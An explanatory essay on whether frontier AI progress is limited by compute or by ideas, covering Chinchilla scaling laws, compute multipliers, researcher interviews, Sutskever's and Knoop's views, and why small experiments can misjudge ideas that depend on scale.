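# Is frontier AI progress limited by compute or by ideas, and which ideas need testing at large scale?

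## What does it mean for AI progress to be limited by compute or by ideas?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Building a better one takes compute, the amount of calculation used to train and run models, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) or hours of chip time. It also takes ideas for better model designs, data and training procedures. Researchers disagree about which is scarcer. The dispute is hard to settle because a laboratory can rarely tell whether an idea works without using compute to train models with it.

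### Training, loss and the scaling law

Most frontier models are built around a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have billions of them. In training, a program feeds the network text, compares its predictions with the token that came next, and shifts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. The loss measures the remaining error as the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A loss of 2.53 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8%, and a loss of 1.97 to about 14%.

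Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the data. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for the network's finite size, and B/D^b is the penalty for the finite amount of training text. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. The two penalties together are the reducible loss, the part of the loss that more compute can remove.

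Training a model takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains the six: for each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. With a fixed compute budget, training a larger network therefore means using less text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, and tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute budget.

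*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later reconstructed much of the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. They imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used. For two models with that ratio, the corrected formula gives the following.

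| | Small model | Chinchilla's size |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 1 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 20 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.357 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.356 | 0.075 |
| Reducible loss | 0.713 | 0.157 |
| Total loss | 2.530 | 1.974 |

The larger run uses 4,900 times the compute and has about 4.5 times less reducible loss. When a laboratory keeps model size and data in balance, reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.178. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports the same exponent from a fresh fit to the Chinchilla data. At that rate, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes nearly fifty times the compute.

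The formula is an approximation. It adds separate terms for model size and data, but *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that their effects are not fully separable. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version with one more exponent that links the two terms. The two versions agree closely on small models, but at frontier scale their estimates of the best ratio of data to parameters differ by a factor of 100.

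### The compute multiplier

The scaling law describes how performance improves with compute for a given method. An idea helps if it gets better performance from the same compute, and the gain is usually measured in units of compute. An idea's compute multiplier is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one at a given scale. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same measure, defining one method as two times better than another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. The paper calculates that Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data was equivalent to using two to four times as much compute at the scale of the largest models of the time.

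In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measure how much a new idea helps by its "compute-equivalent gain". To calculate it, researchers train one model with the old method and another with the new idea, using the same compute C for each. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to match the second model's performance, and divide C′ by C.

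With the old method, the small model in the table reaches a loss of 2.530 using 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Suppose a new training recipe reaches 2.447 with the same compute. According to the scaling law, the old method would need about 1.4 billion parameters and 28 billion tokens to match that, or 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. This is twice the compute, so the multiplier is 2.

A multiplier of 2 lowers the loss by 0.083 in the small model but by only 0.018 at Chinchilla's size. In the small model, a drop of 0.018 would correspond to a multiplier of about 1.16. A raw difference in loss therefore means little without knowing the scale at which it was measured.

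Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of about 2, and occasionally finds one of about 10. He says the companies spend the savings on training smarter models. This motivates the notion of effective compute, which is the compute of a training run times the multiplier of the methods used in it. A laboratory that triples its training compute and also finds a twofold multiplier has six times the effective compute.

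A multiplier depends on both the measure of performance and the scale at which it is measured. Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times the compute, because many techniques help with only one kind of task. Some ideas have multipliers that grow with model size, while others help less in larger models or even hurt performance, which causes much of the difficulty in testing them.

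### Three uses of compute and four parts of an idea

Laboratories spend compute on experiments, on the final training runs that produce released models, and on serving users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe a long period of exploration before a final run, in which companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. This exploration and other development work cost more than the final runs at the companies they studied. Serving users requires the same chips. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and all research and training. A shortage of compute for experiments is therefore partly a choice, since a company can move chips from one use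 to another if it accepts smaller models or fewer customers.

The word "ideas" also covers several kinds of work: thinking of an idea, building it into working code, choosing it over the alternatives, and checking whether the results bear it out. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about how they divide their work. They spent relatively little time on high-level planning and conceptual thinking, though these were crucial to whether a project was productive. They spent a great deal of time writing and debugging code. All eight expected automation over the following five years to focus on this implementation work rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results.

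A laboratory can be short of one of these parts without being short of the others. It may have more proposals than it can use but too few people who can tell which ones are good. Or it may choose well and then wait months for engineers to make a new design run efficiently on thousands of chips. More research labour, meaning thinking, coding and analysis by people or AI systems, eases the shortage in whichever part it goes into. Better research judgement, often called taste, mostly improves the choice of proposals, so the laboratory needs fewer experiments for each success.

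### The marginal test

Something limits AI progress if having more of it would make progress faster. Compute is a tighter limit than ideas if a laboratory would progress faster with twice the experiment compute and the same staff than with twice as many good researchers and the same compute.

Compute and ideas can both limit progress at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the product of compute and the number of researchers. Doubling either one then raises the pace by 41%, and doubling both doubles it, so neither is the only limit. Now suppose instead that every researcher needs exactly one cluster of chips and cannot use a second. In a laboratory with equal numbers of each, doubling only the researchers or only the clusters would achieve nothing. Which case is closer to reality depends on how easily labour can substitute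 for compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as an open question, because researchers can replace some experiments by designing and selecting the rest more carefully.

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, observe that one might expect a company to settle where an extra dollar adds roughly as much progress whether it goes to compute or to salaries. Neither input is then scarcer per dollar, but the company can still look limited by compute on the doubling test. If it spends four times as much on experiment compute as on researchers, then 1% more compute costs four times as much as 1% more staff, so at the balance point it must also yield four times the progress. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about this company and still disagree about whether compute limits it, because one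 compares doublings and the other compares dollars. Real companies may be some way from the balance point since, as Greenblatt and Lifland add, they effectively cannot pay more to get much better or faster employees.

When a laboratory is limited by compute, experiments have to wait their turn to run. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, one researcher described a backlog of tasks waiting to run, and inferred that abundant cognitive labour would not speed things up enormously. The backlog is evidence that chips are scarce, but some of the experiments in it may not be worth running. If researchers with better judgement could cut half of them without losing any discoveries, the laboratory would benefit as much as if it had doubled its compute for experiments.

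The result of the test also varies between laboratories. A company behind the frontier can learn what works from publications, rumours and the behaviour of leading models, as Denain and Wu point out, so it should need fewer experiments of its own. A company at the frontier has nobody to copy and faces many plausible directions.

Which input limits progress more also changes over time, because the inputs grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. If the number of good researchers grows more slowly than that, labour becomes more of a limit relative to compute. AI that writes code has the opposite effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain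 in productivity. Once ideas are quick to implement, waiting for chips and knowing which ideas to build both matter more.

### Limits on scaling and limits on research

"Scaling is limited" and "research is limited" are different claims. The first means that money, chips or data will stop the compute used in final training runs from growing, or that further growth will bring too little improvement. The second is about the multiplier, and means that laboratories cannot find better methods any faster. Both scaling and research need compute, but scaling uses it in final runs to apply what a laboratory already knows, while research uses it in experiments to find out more.

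The compute used for final training runs can fall while a company's total compute for research and development rises. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But the company's spending on research and development compute was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are counted. Epoch AI explains the smaller final run by saying that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to scale up post-training, the further training that follows the initial pass over text, and that market pressure left it no time to do so. If so, know-how and time limited the size of the run, and more chips alone would not have made it larger.

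The two limits also affect each other. A separate essay in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that much of the measured progress in methods may come from using a few older ideas in larger and larger training runs, where they help more. If so, stopping scaling would also slow this measured progress, even in a lab with plenty of researchers.

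## Who says the limit is compute, who says it is ideas, and why?

The dispute is older than language models. In 2019 Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it for good results), published an essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power had far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built expert knowledge into their systems. This helped for a while, but systems that relied on search or learning overtook these as computing got cheaper.

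Sutton's essay is about which kind of idea to look for, and it leaves open whether laboratories have enough of them. Search and learning are themselves ideas, and researchers had to find the versions that keep improving with more compute, though people often cite the essay as an argument for buying chips. According to Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, every guest on the venture capital firm's podcast admires the essay, including Mike Knoop, who thinks ideas are the limit. Knoop complains that the field has not yet applied the lesson to architecture, the way a network's parts are arranged. Most researchers still design architectures by hand when a computer could search for them.

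### The case for compute

The most direct testimony that compute is the limit comes from five researchers Forethought interviewed in March 2024, all current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast, while compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its usual rate. This would multiply research labour by 900. The researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress, and how much faster experiments would go if the copies removed particular kinds of waste. The table converts their answers into multiples of the normal speed.

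| Researcher | Overall progress | No bugs in experiments | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of staff and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | less than from no bugs | more than from no bugs | about the same as from no bugs |
| 3 | 20 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "massively" faster | little effect |
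| 5 | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 |

If the pace of research were proportional to the square root of compute times labour, as in the earlier illustration, 900 times the labour would make progress 30 times faster. All five expected less than that, most of them because experiments take time to run. One listed many places where training could improve, including network design, data selection and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as how far each update moves the parameters), but said that testing any of these changes would still take compute. Another doubted that many small experiments could replace large ones. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

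The interviews are weak evidence about which input was scarcer in laboratories in 2024, because with 900 times as much labour, almost anything else would become the limit. Only one of the five interviewees described a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Forethought found the interviewees through its professional contacts, and considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. One interviewee was glad to hear that others expected a compute bottleneck, because the alternative, AI improving itself through software alone, sounded terrifying. The estimates also vary widely. Researcher 3 thought better allocation of staff and chips could speed up a project by 10 to 100 times, while researcher 5 put the gain at 5%.

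Another argument that compute is the limit is that leading laboratories can easily afford more software engineers, who are cheap compared with the chips they use. If more engineers would greatly speed up research, the laboratories should already have hired them. The laboratories also keep their chips busy around the clock, so extra staff would have no idle chips for more experiments.

The reply is that hiring more engineers does little to speed up the work. Ten engineers rarely finish a job in a tenth of the time one would take, and one of Forethought's interviewees noted that a project can slow down as it grows, because engineers have to review one another's code. An engineer who worked ten times as fast would be worth far more than ten ordinary ones, but no lab could hire such a person. The lack of mass hiring therefore shows only that more ordinary engineers would help little, and engineering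 could still be scarce.

### The case for engineering

Some people who follow the field closely conclude that execution is the scarce input. They think engineering makes up most of the labour in AI research. They also think that good taste in ideas matters but many researchers have it, and that the ability to build things quickly is at least as valuable. Their view is supported by how laboratories hire, since they compete for strong engineers about as hard as for research scientists, and by Owen's interviewees, who spent a large share of their time on code.

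Engineering can also relieve a shortage of compute. If training code runs twice as fast, a laboratory can run as many experiments as it could with twice the chips. Researcher 2 in Forethought's interviews thought that better use of mixed-precision training, which does part of the arithmetic with fewer digits, could alone double training speed. A laboratory that appears short of chips may therefore be short of people who can use them efficiently.

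People who think compute is the main limit answer that the hard part of engineering is fitting a new technique into an existing system. A frontier training run combines many techniques that can interfere with each other. For example, one may save time by storing numbers in a format that another cannot use, so engineers have to drop one or find a way around the conflict. Few people understand the whole system, from the chips up, well enough to do this, and adding many fast junior programmers would not make up for the shortage.

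Forethought's interviews suggest that both sides are right about different experiments. Coding time is the main constraint on small experiments, so faster programming would allow many more of them. Large experiments spend most of their time running, and bugs waste little of that time because researchers usually fix them in smaller trials first. Faster programming therefore helps more if researchers can learn from small experiments what they would learn from large ones.

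### The case for judgement

Another view is that the same chips yield very different amounts of progress depending on who uses them. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about this. One argued that choosing experiments well is a crucial skill but that many people already have it. This interviewee thought even perfect choices would bring only modest gains, because results are noisy and past experiments give limited guidance on what to try next. Another guessed that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than all the rest. If so, someone who could recognise those few in advance could make as much progress as others would with much more compute.

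Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that thinking up new ideas was "a modest part of the work" of research. More of the work was understanding results, which meant working out why a network had behaved unexpectedly, what could have gone wrong and which experiment to run next. He called his early work on image recognition a new understanding of very old things. He also said that hardware was "just not an issue" for the ideas he wanted to try.

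If Sutskever is right, the number of proposals is a poor measure of whether a laboratory is short of ideas. A team can write a proposal quickly, while it may need months to explain why its last ten experiments failed, and that explanation may help it decide which of the next hundred to skip. But Sutskever's own record is weak evidence for how much judgement can achieve, because interviewers seek out people whose bets succeeded and seldom those who were equally confident and wrong.

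### The case for new ideas

Sutskever later became the best-known advocate of the view that the field lacks ideas. He left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) to do research without the pressure of selling products. He made the argument at length in *Ilya Sutskever*, his second interview with Patel, in November 2025.

Sutskever says that from 2012 to 2020 researchers tinkered and looked for interesting results. From about 2020 to 2025 they scaled up one recipe, training ever larger networks on ever more text. Companies liked this because spending more on the recipe reliably brought improvement, whereas spending on research might bring nothing. They all ended up doing the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas". He thinks the field is now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers", because text for training is finite and he does not believe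 that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

Sutskever thinks AI lacks a way of learning that generalises as well as human learning does, so that skill at one task carries over to others. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain part of this, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning, and that machines could have one too. He has opinions about what it is but declines to discuss them publicly. He admits that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the brain a less encouraging example for AI.

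He accepts that compute was the limit in the 1990s, when, he says, people had good ideas but could demonstrate them only at a tiny scale, which convinced nobody. He thinks a laboratory can now test a new idea on a computer far smaller than the largest available. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current boom, ran on two graphics chips. He says the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips in any experiment, equivalent to perhaps two modern ones.

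Patel objected that the transformer won acceptance as researchers confirmed its value at larger and larger scales, not because of one small experiment. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a company with 50 promising ideas and less compute than its rivals could tell which was the next transformer and which would break down.

Sutskever replied that SSI had more compute for research than outsiders assumed, because it had raised $3 billion and its larger competitors spend much of their money on serving customers and on staff who build and sell products. Patel pointed out that public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments alone at $5 billion to $6 billion a year. Epoch AI's projection for 2025 implies an even wider gap. Even if SSI had spent all $3 billion in one year, it would have had only a third of OpenAI's budget for research and development compute. Sutskever also argued that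 competitors divide their compute among many projects, while SSI can concentrate on one. Concentrating compute helps a company that has already chosen the right idea much more than one that still has 50 to compare.

He also conceded that more compute helps anyone who wants to build the very best system, and that it becomes one of the main differences between companies when they all follow the same approach. He soon qualified his remarks about scaling. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that something important would still be missing.

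Mike Knoop reaches a similar conclusion from test results. He co-founded ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, sets of puzzles meant to test whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar rules. In a June 2025 interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize's Mike Knoop* (2025), he said the field was limited by ideas and no longer by compute. He noted that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had improved far more at mathematics and coding than at legal reasoning. Legal work also depends on consistent logic, so he took this as early evidence that the new training taught particular subjects and not reasoning in general. In an interview the next day, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop* (2025), he added that progress on the second ARC-AGI benchmark had slowed, though it was far from solved.

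Knoop and Chollet (2024) argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was not enough by itself. They proposed combining it with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that solves the task. The results of ARC Prize's 2025 contest give this view some support. The winning entry solved 24% of the hidden puzzles in the second benchmark, and ARC Prize (2025) gave its top paper award to a paper on a method that uses tiny networks.

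But a model's failure on a test cannot show whether compute or ideas are lacking. Nobody may have had the right idea yet, or a lab may have the idea in its backlog but not have tested it at the scale where it works. More compute might also be enough without any new idea. Knoop himself said in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 at its high setting was the most accurate model, provided the user did not care about cost or delay. A tiny network that does well on one family of puzzles also leaves the main question open, because its success does not show whether the same method would improve a frontier model. And test scores from mid-2025 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

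### Different meanings of "idea"

Much of the disagreement arises because the speakers mean different things by "idea". Forethought's interviewees were mostly talking about improvements to existing methods, such as a better optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) or a cleaner dataset. Researcher 2 thought that changes to architecture, data selection and optimisers could each double the speed of progress on a project. Sutskever means a new principle of learning, and Knoop means a departure from pure deep learning. A laboratory can easily have more improvements to existing methods than it can test, and it could still lack the kind of idea that Sutskever or Knoop wants.

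The distinction also appears in the interviews. One of Forethought's researchers expected a change of approach as important as the transformer within three to ten years, and thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it. Another interviewee expected that once researchers had used up the easy improvements to the existing recipe, further improvements would bring diminishing returns without more compute.

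Two factual disagreements remain. The first is whether current methods can produce a system that learns as well as a person. Sutskever expects them to keep improving but never to do this, however large the training runs become. Anyone who thinks scaling them up will be enough has less need for a new principle. The second is how large a test an idea needs. If two modern chips are enough to recognise an idea as important as the transformer, a shortage of compute cannot explain why nobody has found the next one. But if its early results look much like those of 49 other ideas, compute is the limit even for a company whose researchers have already thought of it.

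### Interests, and what changed in 2026

Most of these speakers have reasons to prefer their own answer. Forethought's interviewees had worked for companies that raise money to buy chips, though they spoke anonymously, so they had little to gain from promoting the case for compute. SSI raised its first billions by promising ideas it has not disclosed. ARC Prize rewards people for new ideas, and its benchmarks attract the most attention when larger models cannot solve them.

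Sutskever's company, SSI, has since moved to expand its compute. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported in July that Nvidia had taken a substantial stake in SSI, which expected to have ten times as much compute within 12 months. According to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, Sutskever said that SSI now had research worth scaling up and that a large Nvidia computer would let it do so.

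This fits what he said in November 2025 if SSI found its idea with modest compute and now wants to use it to build a powerful system. In that case, the company was limited by ideas until it had a good one, and then by compute. It fits less well if SSI needs the new machines to find out whether the idea works, because Sutskever had told Patel that the company already had enough compute to convince itself and anyone else. Nvidia invested after unusual access to SSI's secret research, which suggests that it saw something promising, but Nvidia also gained a customer that had relied mainly on Google's chips. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that SSI had raised $7 billion in total and might soon show a product, which, if it works, would let outsiders judge the idea for the first time.

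## Why can a small experiment give the wrong verdict on an idea?

A small experiment can give the wrong verdict on a scale-dependent idea, meaning one whose compute multiplier changes markedly with scale. Sutskever's claim that a modest computer is enough to judge an idea assumes that whatever works best in small models will also work best in large ones, which is false for these ideas. A small experiment can also measure an idea badly, and so give the wrong answer even about small models. These errors arise through five mechanisms, all of which can make a laboratory reject a good idea. Some can also make it accept a bad one, and it may discover the mistake only after using far more compute.

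### Loss curves that cross

Two methods can improve with compute at different rates. Let x be the compute of a training run relative to the small test, so that the test itself has x = 1. Suppose, for illustration, that reducible loss follows these formulas:

Old method: 2.0 · x^−0.05

New method: 2.1 · x^−0.06

The new method starts with a higher loss, but its loss falls faster. Its multiplier m satisfies 2.0 · (m·x)^−0.05 = 2.1 · x^−0.06, so m = 0.377 · x^0.2.

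| Compute (x) | Old method's reducible loss | New method's reducible loss | New compared with old | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.100 | 5.0% higher | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.783 | 1.829 | 2.6% higher | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.589 | 1.593 | 0.3% higher | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1.416 | 1.387 | 2.0% lower | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.262 | 1.208 | 4.2% lower | 2.4 |

In the small test, the new method appears to waste more than 60% of the compute. The curves cross near x = 130, and at x = 10,000 the new method does as well as the old one would with 2.4 times the compute. These curves are flatter than Chinchilla's, which makes the multipliers more extreme. With Chinchilla's exponent of 0.178, a 5% higher reducible loss would give a multiplier of 0.76 instead of 0.38.

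Real methods differ in slope. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) fits different exponents to transformers and to LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

A bad idea can look good in a small test. If we swap the two formulas so that the old method has the steeper curve, the new method has a multiplier of 2.3 in the small test but only 0.49 at x = 10,000. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024) reports a real case, in which a package of three changes lowered the loss of small models and made them less sensitive to the learning rate. One of the changes rescales the gradient, the signal that tells the optimiser how to move each parameter. Above 2–3 × 10^20 FLOP, about twice the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, models without the package did better. Xiao could not tell whether the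 changes harm large models or just require a different rule for setting the learning rate.

### An ability the idea needs

Some ideas, such as reinforcement learning on hard problems, depend on an ability that small models lack. In a common version, the model attempts the same problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If a small model fails every attempt, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the group.

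*From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) gives the probability that all G attempts in a group fail as (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that each attempt succeeds. With 64 attempts per group, a model that succeeds 1% of the time finds at least one success in 47% of groups, while a model that succeeds 0.001% of the time does so in only 0.06% of groups. A laboratory that tried the method only on the weaker model would probably see no improvement.

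The two models need not differ much in skill. *E3-TIR* (2026) notes that success rates collapse on long tasks because the model has to get every step right. With a 50% chance at each of ten independent steps, it completes the task about 0.1% of the time. By the same arithmetic, 32% reliability at each step gives a success rate of 0.001% and 63% gives 1%, so roughly doubling the reliability of each step makes success on the whole task about a thousand times more frequent.

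Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured such a threshold directly in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models on puzzles where a familiar tool usually works, but the model should switch to another after a few failures. They changed the games in the training data to control how often the model tried switching before reinforcement learning began. The outcome was nearly always all or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine puzzle rules and 53 for all nine.

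The expected number of groups containing a winning switch, which the researchers calculated before training, predicted whether a run would succeed. A run had a 50% chance of learning with about 35 such groups, 10% with 10, and 90% with 80. If 35 also applied to the two models with 64 attempts, the stronger would need about 74 groups in total for a 50% chance, and the weaker about 55,000. The exact threshold is specific to these puzzles and this training recipe, but near any such threshold a single run is a poor guide because its success depends on luck.

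*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar pattern in much larger models. Its developers first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which "consistently failed" to improve meaningfully on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. The method worked when they moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion.

However, a model's size was only a rough guide to its ability. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 competition, compared with 7.9% for a version trained to follow instructions instead. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists another 7-billion-parameter model that reached 56.4% through reinforcement learning, higher than the 47.0% DeepSeek had obtained with a 32-billion-parameter model.

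### A problem that only large models have

An idea can also solve a problem that small models do not have, in which case a small test will show its drawbacks and none of its benefits.

A small experiment on short texts can miss benefits that appear only on longer ones. Attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on others, compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead, so its computation grows only in proportion to length. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, who leads the initial training of models at the AI company MiniMax, says that linear attention should in theory start to save computation at a few thousand tokens. It would save none in an experiment on 512-token texts, the length Xiao used.

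Tests on short texts can also miss a weakness that appears on longer ones. Sliding-window attention saves compute by letting each token draw only on recent text. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares a model that mixes windowed and full attention with one that uses full attention throughout. On two tests of finding information in texts of 32,000 tokens, both models scored 99. At 128,000 tokens, the mixed model scored 72 on one test and 93 on the other, while the full-attention model scored 90 and 99.

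Training can also become unstable in large networks. Xiao trained networks of increasing width, meaning more numbers in each layer, at a fixed learning rate. The results improved steadily up to a width of 3,072, where the loss shot up early in training before recovering. The narrow networks had no such spike. QK-Norm, a technique that rescales the numbers that attention compares, removed the spike and improved the larger networks.

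A third reason is communication between chips. A small model fits on one chip, while a large one is spread over thousands that must keep exchanging data. Suppose that chips in a large run spend 40% of their time waiting for one another, and that a new design halves the waiting but needs 2% more arithmetic. The large run becomes 23% faster, but a test on a single chip becomes 2% slower because it had no waiting to reduce. A lab that measured compute in FLOP rather than chip-hours would miss the benefit even in the large run.

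### Settings tuned for the old method

A laboratory has usually spent a long time tuning its hyperparameters for the method it already uses. A new method may need different values. If researchers test it with the old values, they may be comparing a well-tuned method with a badly tuned one.

A small tuning error can reverse the verdict. According to the Chinchilla formula, an idea with a compute multiplier of 1.2 lowers the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model from 2.530 to about 2.507. A poor learning rate that raised the loss by 1% would cancel the whole gain.

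The best settings also change with scale. In *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*, Metz chose a learning rate for simple image-recognition networks by testing widths of 64 to 256. With that rate, the results of eight networks fell neatly on a line, over a more than hundredfold range of widths. But a network somewhat more than ten times wider than the largest of these did far worse than the line predicted. Metz then tried 12 learning rates at each of 12 widths and found that wider networks needed lower rates. With a lower rate, the large network performed close to the original prediction. The large experiment had been misleading because it used a learning rate chosen on small networks.

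Xiao's unstable networks had a similar fault. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to width reduced the instability even without QK-Norm. Up to a width of 1,024, this rule and the fixed rate gave almost identical results, so a small test could not have shown which was better. In wider networks, the rule gave increasingly better results than the fixed rate, with or without QK-Norm, so someone who had only added QK-Norm would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

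Tuning can also make a bad idea look good. Researchers tend to work hardest on the method they have just invented. If they try fifty settings for it and leave the old method on its defaults, some of the apparent gain comes from the extra tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so the risk is greater in small models.

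### Noise, and tests that small models fail

Two runs of the same method end with slightly different losses, because the starting parameters and the order of the training text are random. Most improvements are small, so this noise can hide a real one or make a worthless idea look good. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas, of which 10 are good. Its experiments detect half of the good ideas, and noise makes 5% of the worthless ones look good. The laboratory would then approve about five good ideas and four or five worthless ones. Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many runs.

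Laboratories ultimately care about what a model can do, but a small model's test scores may also fail to show whether an idea helps. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks, only models trained with a lot of compute score above chance. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four possible answers each. A model that knows nothing scores about 25%, give or take 1.4 percentage points through luck. If a new idea helps it learn the answers to 1% of the questions and it guesses the rest, its expected score rises to 25.75%, a gain too small to distinguish from luck.

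Small models can handle other tests, but those tests miss the harm an idea does. Before M2, MiniMax built a model that combined full attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. Sun writes that small versions of this hybrid did as well as full attention on the benchmarks of the day, but that larger versions were clearly worse at reasoning that requires several connected steps. MiniMax devised measures that tracked this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but Sun did not know whether those measures would still predict real performance in even larger models. The company returned to full attention for M2.

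### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If an ability is absent up to a certain model size and then appears all at once, small experiments won't reveal it. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called such abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates their definition, under which models perform at random up to a certain scale and well above random beyond it.

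Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. For example, if a ten-token answer earns credit only when every token is right, a model whose accuracy on each token rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90% has its score go from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that the three researchers found mostly smooth improvement on continuous measures, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

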